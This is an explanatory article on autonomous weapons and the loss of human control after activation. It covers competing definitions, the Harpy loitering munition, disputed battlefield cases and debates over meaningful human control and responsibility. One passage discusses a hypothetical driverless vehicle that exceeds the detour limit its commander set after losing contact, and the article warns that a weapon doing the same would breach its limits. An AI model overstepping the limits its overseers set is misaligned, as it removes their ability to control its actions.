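# Loss of human control over autonomous weapons after activation

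## What an autonomous weapon is and how one is used

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. That person may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, because its sensors and software determine those details afterwards. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers them by radio and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence, and armed forces have used a few of them for decades. Concerns about losing control focus on the period between the last action a human must take and the moment the weapon uses force. The length of that period, and what the human has already decided when it begins, vary greatly between weapons.

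### The definition and the dispute over it

The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that covers these weapons in the US armed forces. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, the system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition is based on what the weapon does and mentions neither artificial intelligence nor lethality. It expressly includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack.

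Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mostly on whether it selects its own targets. The Department defines selecting as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. If an operator does that, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if it then flies, tracks and homes in by itself. An operator who chooses one particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a group. Choosing only a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, doesn't count as selecting, because the weapon then finds and selects the individual tanks itself.

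Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) applies this distinction to a hypothetical case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive does not settle whether the brigade or the software chose those targets.

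The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a definition with the same core as the American one. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* finds that the American definition, the ICRC's and those of the groups campaigning for a ban share one necessary condition, that the weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) likewise treats the American and ICRC definitions as variants of one "standard view", on which a weapon is autonomous if it has autonomy in what the ICRC calls the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets.

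The American wording describes what the operator no longer has to do, while the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts more stress on what sets the weapon off. It proposes a ban on weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. On that approach, a landmine closely resembles a drone with image recognition. Lundgren and Wood point out that landmines fit the American wording on its own too, but the Department excludes mines from its directive in a separate clause. The directive's semi-autonomous category depends partly on intention, since it covers any weapon that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. A weapon technically able to choose its own targets can therefore count as semi-autonomous because of how its owners intend to use it.

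Neither wording has the force of international law. States have discussed the subject since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They have found it hard to agree on a definition because it would determine what a later rule forbids. A government can use a narrow definition to say that it has no autonomous weapons. Britain used to reserve the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could declare that it had no such weapons and wanted none. A broad definition would include missile interceptors that many states already own and want to keep. Lundgren and Wood observe that the American wording, read literally, even covers combat dogs and human soldiers, so they would add the words "machine-based" to exclude them.

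Lundgren and Wood also reject a stricter academic definition, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to rewrite its own rules of behaviour. They argue that no such weapon could pass a legal review, so adopting the definition would settle the question of legality in advance. This objection seems overstated, because any computer changes its internal states as it runs. The objection applies only to the rewriting of rules, which the definition makes optional.

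In September 2026 a CCW group of governmental experts agreed on a text. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states joined the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lundgren and Wood report that the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention from its human operator, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Hours before the adoption, the group's chair called this a "working characterization", according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and left future understandings open. The treaty's review conference in November ended with a mandate for two more years of talks and no binding rules, A News reported, so states still have no definition with legal force.

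The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, covers the session of 1 September, in that last week, when states disagreed about which weapons to exempt. Norway understood the draft to exempt a weapon only where the operator had picked one highly individual target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group with a clear common identity, such as a convoy of tanks on a particular road. On that reading, a weapon used against three chosen enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be exempt. To exempt a weapon, the draft also required the operator to have determined the moment of engagement. China objected that weapons which go off passively have existed since the First World War and that nobody who uses one knows the moment in advance, so the condition would bring many weapons that are not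 autonomous under the draft. Israel thought the essential question was who determines the target.

The chair's final reading was close to the Pentagon's. If the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified a particular formation, they have chosen the target. If they have named only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack, the weapon fits the description.

### Activation, target profile and engagement

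Activation is the last human act needed before the weapon may select and attack targets on its own. It can be launching the weapon or switching on a gun already in place. The Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon relies on the word "activated", which the department does not define.

The weapon then searches for a match to its target profile, the sensor pattern that its software treats as a target, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. People decide what goes into the profile, and in that sense they have a part in every attack, but the profile describes only a type of target, and the software finds the particular object that fits it. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft of the September wording, said explicitly that a weapon does not stop being an autonomous weapon because a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Sari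 (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, puts more weight on the human role, arguing that even a genuinely autonomous weapon never does all of the selecting, because operational and legal criteria progressively narrow the set of possible targets. Sari would base the definition on how the work is divided between operator and system.

An engagement is the weapon's use of force against one target, and a single activation can lead to many engagements. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the human operators did not intend as targets. The Department's definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Because the definition depends on what the operators intended, a weapon can work exactly as designed and still carry out an unintended engagement, for instance if a civilian lorry matches a target profile written for military lorries.

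### From choosing each target to choosing none

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed a five-step scale for dividing the work between human and program. Amoroso and Tamburrini reproduce it with slight changes. The last column adds the phrases "in", "on" and "out of the loop", which soldiers, officials and journalists use more often than the scale's numbers.

| Step | What the program does | What the human does | Usual phrase |
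|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the choice of target to the human | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override the choice or abort the attack | On the loop |
| 5 | Selects and attacks, following goals set at planning or activation | Takes no further part | Out of the loop |

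Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous from step 4 onward. Just Security likewise treats "in the loop" as roughly equal to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" as closest to the Pentagon's operator-supervised class.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and classes two defensive systems, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile interceptor, as "out of the loop". It does so because a person may be able to control them but cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the same two weapons at step 4. The two sources don't disagree about the machines themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini classify them by the operator's power to intervene, while *Warfare* classifies them by the operator's practical chance of using that power.

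The scale does not account for time. An operator can pick a target by hand, but the munition may reach it much later, when the scene has changed, as with the scattered tanks. A weapon can also move along the scale without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and Just Security says the drone can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts the drone at step 3 by choice.

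### Three weapons

Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at targets without a separate command for each one, because a missile a few seconds away leaves no time for a command. Once the crew have put the gun into that mode, it can fire without any further action from them, but they can watch it and stop it.

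Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s, is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. An operator sets the search area and launches it, after which no human takes any further action. Harpy circles over the area until its receiver picks up an enemy radar, then dives into the transmitter. The operator does not need to know which radar it will hit, or whether any radar will be switched on.

The image-homing drone, a newer type, carries a camera and software that recognises objects. The last human action depends on how the makers and users have set it up. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 piloted the drone and gave up control only for the final dive, when it could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed. In other designs, the software picks the target itself by comparing the camera image with a stored profile,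 so the last human action is the launch. Makers put the targeting on board mainly because jamming can cut the radio link between drone and pilot.

### What is known of their use in war

Militaries openly use defensive weapons that fire under human supervision. Besides Phalanx and Iron Dome, Amoroso and Tamburrini name the German MANTIS system. There is much less evidence that weapons that go out and search for targets are in use.

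The most frequently cited case is the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, in the country's second civil war. A United Nations panel of experts reported on it to the Security Council in 2021. According to Just Security, the drones identified and engaged logistics convoys and retreating rival forces with no data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts have concluded that they were fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says that a human operator fully carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

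The missing data link does not prove that the Kargu-2 acted as an autonomous weapon in Libya. A Switchblade can also finish its attack without a data link, after a person has chosen the target. To prove that the Kargu-2 acted autonomously, one would have to know whether a person or the drone itself chose the convoys, and this cannot be determined from a description of what the drone is able to do.

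Reports from the war in Ukraine leave similar doubts. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, autonomous, and the drone can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is Russia's enemy, but its description may well be accurate because it has wreckage to examine. The description also leaves open how often Russian units use this capability. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, while the drones could correct their flight path after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision.

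Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement that it has not. After the November 2026 conference, A News wrote that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks. This is unlikely to change soon, since a video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Weapons that can select and attack vehicles or people by themselves exist and have reached battlefields. In several of the cases described here, it is plausible that such a weapon carried out a strike without a human choosing the target, but there is no public proof that this happened in any of them.

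### Three duties of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is what they believe it to be.

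Sari divides this duty of verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the specific person or object. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected for attack. A commander who sends a Harpy to search an area for radars can verify a great deal about the area and the kind of radar the enemy uses. But when the commander orders the launch, the weapon has not yet selected the radar it will strike.

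## What passes to the software at activation, and whether that is a loss of control

By the time a commander orders the launch of a radar-hunting munition, people have made most of the decisions about the attack. They have chosen the enemy, the area, the kind of target and the day. Critics of autonomous weapons see a loss of human control in the decisions left to the software. Defenders answer that the software only carries out decisions people made earlier, so people never lost control. The two sides can agree on how the weapon works, but they disagree mainly about whether controlling the rule the software follows also means controlling each attack that results from it.

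### One launch of a Harpy

An air force that plans to send aircraft through defended airspace at night may want to disable the enemy's radars first. The Harpy is designed for this job. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

Before launch, air force staff choose the area where the munition will circle and the radio frequencies it will search for. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) gives its range as 200 kilometres and its endurance as nine hours. A rocket launches it from its canister, and it flies to the area by waypoints. There its receiver searches constantly for radar signals. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, the software compares a suspicious signal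 with a library of hostile emitters, which serves as the target profile, and ranks the threat. After a match, the munition goes into a near-vertical dive and explodes just above the antenna. If the radar goes silent first, the munition can break off the attack and resume circling. It may also circle for hours without finding a match.

| Question | What people settle before launch | What remains for the software |
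|---|---|---|
| What kind of target? | Radars whose signals are in the library | Nothing |
| Which one? | Nothing beyond the kind | The emitter that matches |
| Where? | The search area | The place of the attack and the point from which the dive begins |
| When? | The launch time, and a latest end set by the fuel | The moment of the attack |
| Whether at all? | That an attack may happen | Whether a match occurs and whether the dive continues |

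These details come from sellers and other open sources, and actual use may differ. Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode. Their catalogue also mentions a data link that IAI developed to let operators designate targets remotely. The launch described here does not use that link.

No single person knows enough to work out the result in advance. The programmers know the code, but they may have written the matching rules years earlier, without knowing in which war or near which towns an air force would use them. An operator can know where the front line runs and which radars the enemy owns, but usually doesn't know the code, and so may have no idea how closely a signal must match an entry in the library or which of two matching radars the software would rank first. Good briefings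 can narrow both gaps, but even a well-briefed person can't know which radars will transmit over the next nine hours.

### A fixed rule and an open target

The argument that control passes to the software has six steps.

1. After launch, the munition attacks an object if the signals it receives satisfy a rule that people fixed beforehand.
2. Which object satisfies the rule depends on what transmits in the search area after launch.
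3. No human has this information at activation, and none receives it before the attack.
4. At activation, therefore, people can fix the rule but not its application. The particular target, place and moment remain open.
5. To control an attack, a human must settle its particular target, or be able to change it before the weapon strikes.
6. Therefore no human controls the particular attack.

The first four steps mostly describe the design, but step 3 can fail. If reconnaissance has found a single radar in the search area, on a concrete base and transmitting around the clock, the staff know before launch what the munition will almost certainly hit. The software still does the matching, but in practice the staff have chosen the target. Step 3 is weakest for a short flight over a well-observed area and strongest for a nine-hour flight over an area where the enemy keeps moving its radars. Step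 5, by contrast, states a view of what control is, and most objections to the argument are objections to that view.

A formula separates what people have fixed from what they have not:

target = f(u, s)

People write the weapon's software and enter its settings before launch. The software's output also depends on sensor data that arrive between launch and attack. Those data do not exist yet at activation, so people have fixed how the software will respond to them without knowing what its output will be.

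The formula also helps compare the Harpy with other weapons that nobody can recall. A bullet has no sensor. The shooter picks the target by aiming, and if somebody steps into the line of fire, the bullet hits the wrong person without selecting anyone. A homing missile that a pilot has locked onto an aircraft before launch uses s only to steer. In the New York Times, Lipton (2023) reports that crews generally cannot recall homing munitions after firing them, and cites Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who compares such a munition to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The dog finds its own way to a suspect the police have picked. For a landmine, s is the pressure of a foot or a wheel, and it alone determines the victim.

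The inability to recall a weapon is not enough for a loss of control, since a rifle shot cannot be recalled either. These weapons differ in whether the sensor data change only the path or also the target. The Harpy is like a mine in this respect, but the two differ in how tightly their users limit place and time. Whoever lays a mine fixes the place exactly but hardly limits the time. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that mines can stay in place for long periods, whereas a loitering munition is limited to its flight time, though some types can land, refuel and fly again. The Harpy's crew fix the time to within nine hours and the place only to within an area.

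None of this depends on the weapon being intelligent. A simple mine has no software, and in CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre described the Harpy's technology as decades old and not particularly sophisticated. A more intelligent weapon has a more complicated f, but as long as its target depends on s, people still set a rule without settling which target it will select.

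### Feedback for the weapon but not for the operator

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) traces many modern ideas of control to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In 1948 Wiener described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. In control engineering, a system without feedback is called open-loop. A toaster, for example, heats for two minutes whatever the bread looks like. A thermostat uses closed-loop control because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly.

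The operator's part in the Harpy launch is open-loop, because the operator enters the settings once and afterwards receives no measurements and can make no corrections. The munition's part is closed-loop, because it keeps measuring the radar signal and steering towards it.

A closed loop reduces the difference between what the sensors measure and a reference that somebody has set, but it doesn't correct the reference itself. If the signal comes from a radar that the air force would never have wanted to attack, better homing only makes the munition more likely to hit it. Breaking off the dive when the radar goes silent is a real correction, but it responds only to radio emissions. If the two governments agree on a ceasefire, or a bus stops beside the antenna, the signal doesn't change, so the munition stays on course.

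Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses archery to show that control over a projectile comes in degrees. An expert archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull has meaningful control over the shot. A novice who shoots rashly does not, even if both want to hit the bullseye. Control also depends on the time between decision and effect, and on what can go wrong in between. Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its programmed course. In Devitt's view, a human does not control that arrow, but it still flies in accordance with human intent. This describes the locked homing missile well. It fits the Harpy less well, because the archer has a particular target in mind at release, while the Harpy's operator has only a type of target.

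After a strike, the air force's analysts can examine what the munition hit, and its staff can change the library or the search area before the next launch. Human control over a whole campaign can therefore be closed-loop even though each launch is open-loop. These corrections have some value, but they come too late for people who were near a radar struck by mistake.

### Whether the software is itself human control

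The legal scholar Tim McFarland denies that control passes to the weapon. He makes the argument in *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that followed a 2018 roundtable and does not state the organisation's own position. McFarland argues that software consists of instructions in which people have laid down a decision process. Barring malfunctions, those instructions determine everything the weapon does, including when it attacks. An air force that sends a Harpy instead of a pilot therefore replaces a decision that a human makes "live" with a process that humans defined earlier and a machine executes. On this view, the machine makes no decision of its own, and the control system is the operators' means of controlling the weapon.

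McFarland accepts that autonomous weapons may change the kind of decision people make. Those who activate one may still be choosing individual targets, or they may be making a broader, "more policy-like" decision and relying on software to carry it out case by case. McFarland considers control meaningful if the operation goes as the commander intended and stays within legal and ethical limits. Any human or technical measure that ensures this counts, even if no person is in or on the loop. If human dignity or the public conscience requires a person to take part, McFarland would treat that as a requirement separate from control.

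Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in its performance. They quote a US delegation's view that an operator who reflexively approves every suggested strike exercises little judgment, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". This seems right within limits, since a rule that experts spent months on may reflect more thought than an operator's approval given under time pressure.

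One of several readers who objected to the blog post asked how programmers could control a weapon that keeps learning after they have finished it. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the result as they would any other program, but left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. This is a serious problem for learning weapons, but nothing suggests that the Harpy is one. Bode and Watts examined 24 loitering munitions and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

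Another reader asked whether a programmer's decision to build the software in a certain way corresponds to the weapon's assessment that a particular object is a military objective. The question applies to the Harpy too. McFarland more or less concedes, with the phrase "policy-like", that it does not. Whoever sets a policy decides that the weapon may attack objects of a certain kind, but not whether the thing transmitting behind the next hill is one of them.

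According to Bode and Watts, sensor-based targeting on munitions that fly further and longer appears to have made it less predictable where, when and against whom armies use force. Human control over specific targeting decisions may then become "more nominal than meaningful". They are cautious because public sources reveal little about how crews operate these munitions.

Another difficulty for McFarland is that, if the software is human control, it should be possible to say which human has it. The programmers wrote the rule, somebody else may have compiled the library, and the operator chose the area. This does not refute McFarland, because an organisation can control things that none of its members controls alone. But that requires the members to share what they know. Otherwise, the operator may be using somebody else's rule without knowing how the software will react to the chosen settings.

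Chin and colleagues' definition of control shows where each side is partly right. They wrote it for the debate about losing control of AI in general, in which, they say, most authors never define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. They distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them. To be in control, the entity must be able to set goals and change them. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts whose goals are compatible. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and any claim about it must specify who has it and at what level.

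In the Harpy launch, the entity is the air force and its goal is a safe corridor for one night. The munition may achieve this without hitting anything, if enemy crews switch off their radars for fear of it. The air force can therefore be in control of the night's operation without knowing which radar, if any, the munition will destroy. But it is not fully in control of the individual attack. The munition's loop works, and it handles the disturbance of a radar going silent by returning to circling, but the air force can no longer change the goal. If it cancels the raid an hour after launch, the munition keeps searching for radars to attack. McFarland's claim is plausible about the operation, and the critics' claim about the attack.

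A weakness of this definition is that Chin and colleagues let the goal-setter and the context determine what counts as reliable. An air force that accepted one wrong hit in five would still count as being in control if the corridor stayed open. The safety of bystanders matters to the definition only if the attacker has made it a goal.

Whether control is lost also depends on what the weapon replaces. Chin and colleagues mention the argument that people cannot lose control they never had. If the Harpy replaces a pilot who hunts radars and chooses which one to attack, the air force gives up a choice that the pilot used to make. If the air force never had such pilots, it gives up nothing, but it still carries out attacks whose targets nobody has chosen. For people near the radar, it matters more that nobody chose the target than whether a pilot used to choose it.

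### How much could be settled beforehand

If control required a human to decide on each target, as it does in step 5, the Harpy would by definition be outside human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different standard for "meaningful" human control, the disputed term for sufficient control. Their standard has two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to press a button at the moment of attack. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, is that its effects can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it.

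Both conditions come from the philosophy of free will. As Devitt explains in the 2021 chapter, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from "guidance control". People have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and make the decision themselves without coercion or manipulation. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that such weapons cannot track the legally required reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality, or adapt when the morally relevant facts change.

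The Harpy tracks some human reasons. Its users want to attack hostile radars, and it responds to their signals. They have less reason to attack a radar that has gone silent, and it breaks off the attack when the signal stops. But they also want to spare civilians, whom its receiver cannot detect. This may not matter over open desert with no civilians, but it matters a great deal over a town. Whether the Harpy satisfies the tracking condition therefore depends on where the air force sends it as well as on its design, which is one reason for limits on area and time.

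Tracing is easier to satisfy with the Harpy, because its rule is simple enough for an officer to learn what the munition responds to and what it ignores. A weapon with trained image recognition might respond to more of the facts that people care about, such as a red cross on a roof, while its users understood less of how it reached a result. Improving on one condition can therefore make the other harder to satisfy.

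In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a procedure by which commanders could meet something like the tracing condition. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Devitt asks whether a commander could likewise authorise future actions of a machine that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to follow. This "advance control directive" would describe the weapon and the conditions in which it works, the missions and parameters the directive covers, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which function, and what records the machine must keep.

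Devitt places more weight on preparing the directive than on the document itself. Commanders would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast systems until they could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones to keep their attention from wandering. In Devitt's account, a commander who receives only part of the relevant information does not decide freely and so cannot bear full moral responsibility, just as a patient's signed consent means little if the doctors withheld the facts. Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, a directive ought to set out the justification, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

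For the Harpy, such a directive would do a lot to share knowledge between the officer and the engineers. The officer who signs it would have watched simulated Harpies choose between two radars and seen what happens when a civilian transmitter resembles a military one. The engineers would have learned where the air force meant to use the munition. The directive would make the commander better at predicting f(u, s) for many possible values of s, the signals the Harpy receives, but the actual value would still arrive only after launch.

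Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. According to research Devitt cites, there is plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and real cases rarely match the ones people discussed. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a person, can be restricted to a few functions and won't revise what people have authorised. This is a fair answer for a weapon as limited as the Harpy, but the situation may still change while the machine continues to act as agreed.

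Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) share Devitt's title, *Meaningful Human Command*, but would give machines more freedom. They build on mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which a superior states a mission's purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to accomplish it. They argue that constant human control depends on radio links that an enemy will attack, and that it sacrifices the speed armies want from autonomous machines. They therefore propose that a commander delegate authority to the machine within the "commander's intent", as to a human subordinate.

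Hepworth and colleagues' main example is fictional and does not involve a weapon. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and orders it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves afterwards. They present this as mission command working as it should. That is probably true for an ambulance, but a weapon that behaved the same way could exceed its operating limits whenever it lost contact and its software calculated that the purpose required it. Most people who set such limits would want the weapon to stay within them in that situation.

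Mission command also presupposes that a subordinate understands the purpose of an order, but the Harpy has only a search area and a library, with no representation of the purpose behind them. A human subordinate who knew that the radars were to be put out of action to support a raid would see no point in attacking them after the raid was cancelled. In a table taken largely from earlier work, Hepworth and colleagues rate mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. They add that their approach tries to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than predict its actions, which may be impossible in some circumstances. They thus accept that each decision is still open at activation and ask for better limits on it, but calling the relationship "command" gives the commander no more information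 about the target.

### Who answers for the strike

Suppose the Harpy dives on a transmitter belonging to a civilian airport, and people die. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold their makers and users responsible for what such machines do, because they cannot predict it, yet there is nobody else to hold responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. If a weapon is autonomous enough, Sparrow argued, the programmer did not determine its choice, the commanding officer could not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

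The main reply is that commanders answer for the decision to deploy. Hepworth and colleagues argue that because a series of human decisions leads to the point of deployment, "a chain of responsibility is always present". In the Harpy's case, people approved its purchase, loaded the library, and ordered the launch over an area that contained an airport.

How good this reply is depends on what the commander knew or should have known. If the staff knew, or could easily have found out, that the airport's radar resembled an entry in the library, the commander took an unacceptable risk and is to blame for the deaths. If nobody could have foreseen the confusion, the deaths are an accident like those that other long-range weapons cause. Devitt observes in the 2021 chapter that people have mostly regarded such accidents as terrible but not immoral if those responsible acted to the best of their ability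 and knowledge.

The case is difficult when the information existed but nobody had all of it. Suppose the programmers knew that the software accepts loose matches, the operator knew about the airport, and neither had reason to ask the other. A military court can still hold the commander liable, and perhaps it should, because this gives commanders a reason to ask both. But a liable commander is not necessarily to blame. Devitt names autonomy, knowledge and the capacity to act as conditions of moral responsibility, and uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a complex system's failure without having had the understanding or power to prevent it. The chain of human decisions that Hepworth and colleagues describe could put someone in that position.

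For a munition like the Harpy, most of this gap seems avoidable. Its rule does not change after launch, officers can learn what it responds to, and the military can bar those who have not learned this from ordering a launch. Matthias and Sparrow have a stronger case against weapons whose behaviour even a well-briefed commander cannot foresee. In both cases, however, the commander is responsible for putting everything in the area that might match the weapon's rule at risk of attack. If relatives of the dead ask why the munition struck that airport and not the radar ten kilometres further on, the commander can explain how the rule worked but cannot give a person's reason for choosing the airport, because no person made that choice.

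## How an intention becomes machine behaviour

The rule a munition uses to choose between transmitters starts from something a person wants. Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radars that threaten tomorrow's aircraft and spare civilians. A fellow officer would also understand much of what the commander left unsaid, for instance that a radar with no missiles behind it hardly matters, and that the task lapses if the raid is called off. Software can use none of this until people turn it into things a sensor can measure or a computer can look up. They do so in stages, from an order to a requirement, then a specification, and finally code or a trained model, which produces the weapon's behaviour in response to conditions in the field. At each stage they drop part of the intention or replace it with a stand-in, something measurable that usually accompanies what they want.

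### From the order to the dive

In an example with invented figures, a commander wants to use a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy to destroy radars that threaten friendly aircraft. The commander's staff write an order to attack air-defence radars in a certain area between one and five in the morning and to avoid harming civilians. Because the order defines the threat by place and time, it may include a radar whose battery has run out of missiles and exclude one just outside the area that can still guide a missile to the aircraft.

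A requirement states what the weapon must be able to do. It follows the intention in logical order, but a procurement office wrote it years before anyone planned this raid. The office asked for a munition that finds and destroys radars of listed types within an area that the user sets. The staff planning the raid can use only the settings that the office asked for. If it never asked for a way to mark one battery as harmless, the staff may know that a battery is harmless but have no way to enter that. In the requirement, "spare civilians" becomes mainly a demand that the munition attack nothing outside the list.

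The specification states in writing, and in testable terms, what the software must do. It describes a radar by its frequency band, pulse length and interval between pulses, each with a tolerance. If engineers set the tolerances tightly, the munition will fail to recognise radars whose crews have changed their signal a little, but with loose tolerances a civilian radar may match. Civilians emit no signal the receiver could pick up, so the engineers need a stand-in for them too. A plausible one is a list of hospitals and schools, with a forbidden circle of 300 metres around each.

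Programmers then have to settle whatever the specification left open. For example, the munition may estimate that a radar is 50 metres outside the forbidden circle around a hospital, when that estimate could be off by 100 metres. A programmer can decide whether the munition attacks in this case with one line of code, perhaps without noticing that the line also determines how much risk to impose on patients. In the field, the munition's behaviour depends on that line and on whatever its receiver picks up, including errors.

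Suppose that the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital during the night. The signal is the same as it was in open country, so a munition without the list attacks. A munition with the list does not attack if the hospital is on it. If doctors moved into an empty school last week and nobody updated the list, the munition attacks even though every component worked as specified. The circle can also wrongly protect a radar 250 metres from an abandoned clinic that is still on the list, which leaves aircrews at risk. A human planner would ask how many people are in the building, whether a smaller warhead would do, and whether the aircraft could fly another way, but the munition applies only a distance limit.

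Failures of this kind are easy to overlook, because people tend to look for faults in the machine. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, since replaced, gave an open-ended list of causes of unintended engagements. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, the list included human error, software coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It did not name faulty specifications that programmers have coded correctly, though "unanticipated situations" could cover them. Testers who compare the program with its specification will find coding errors, but they will pass the out-of-date hospital list.

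### Rules that people write and rules that training produces

So far, people have chosen every stand-in themselves. Most existing autonomous weapons work this way, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). In its example of an air defence system, the program triggers the weapon if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and on a certain kind of trajectory. The program applies this rule exactly as written, so it would also trigger the weapon against an airliner that met both conditions. But anyone with access to the source code can read the rule, notice that it covers airliners and change it before the weapon goes into service.

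A trained classifier contains no such line. Suppose engineers want a camera drone to recognise vehicles that carry radars. They collect thousands of photographs and label each one "radar vehicle" or "something else". A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The engineers can print every one of these numbers and still be unable to tell what the model responds to. They express their intention only through their choice of photographs and labels.

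The model may therefore rely on a stand-in that nobody chose. The ICRC gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cats on chairs. It may recognise cats only when they sit on chairs, or it may mistake a chair for a cat. Similarly, if most of the radar vehicles in the photographs stand on bare ground and most of the ordinary lorries are on roads, the drone's model may have learned to associate bare ground with radar vehicles. A farmer's lorry in a field could then score highly as a radar vehicle.

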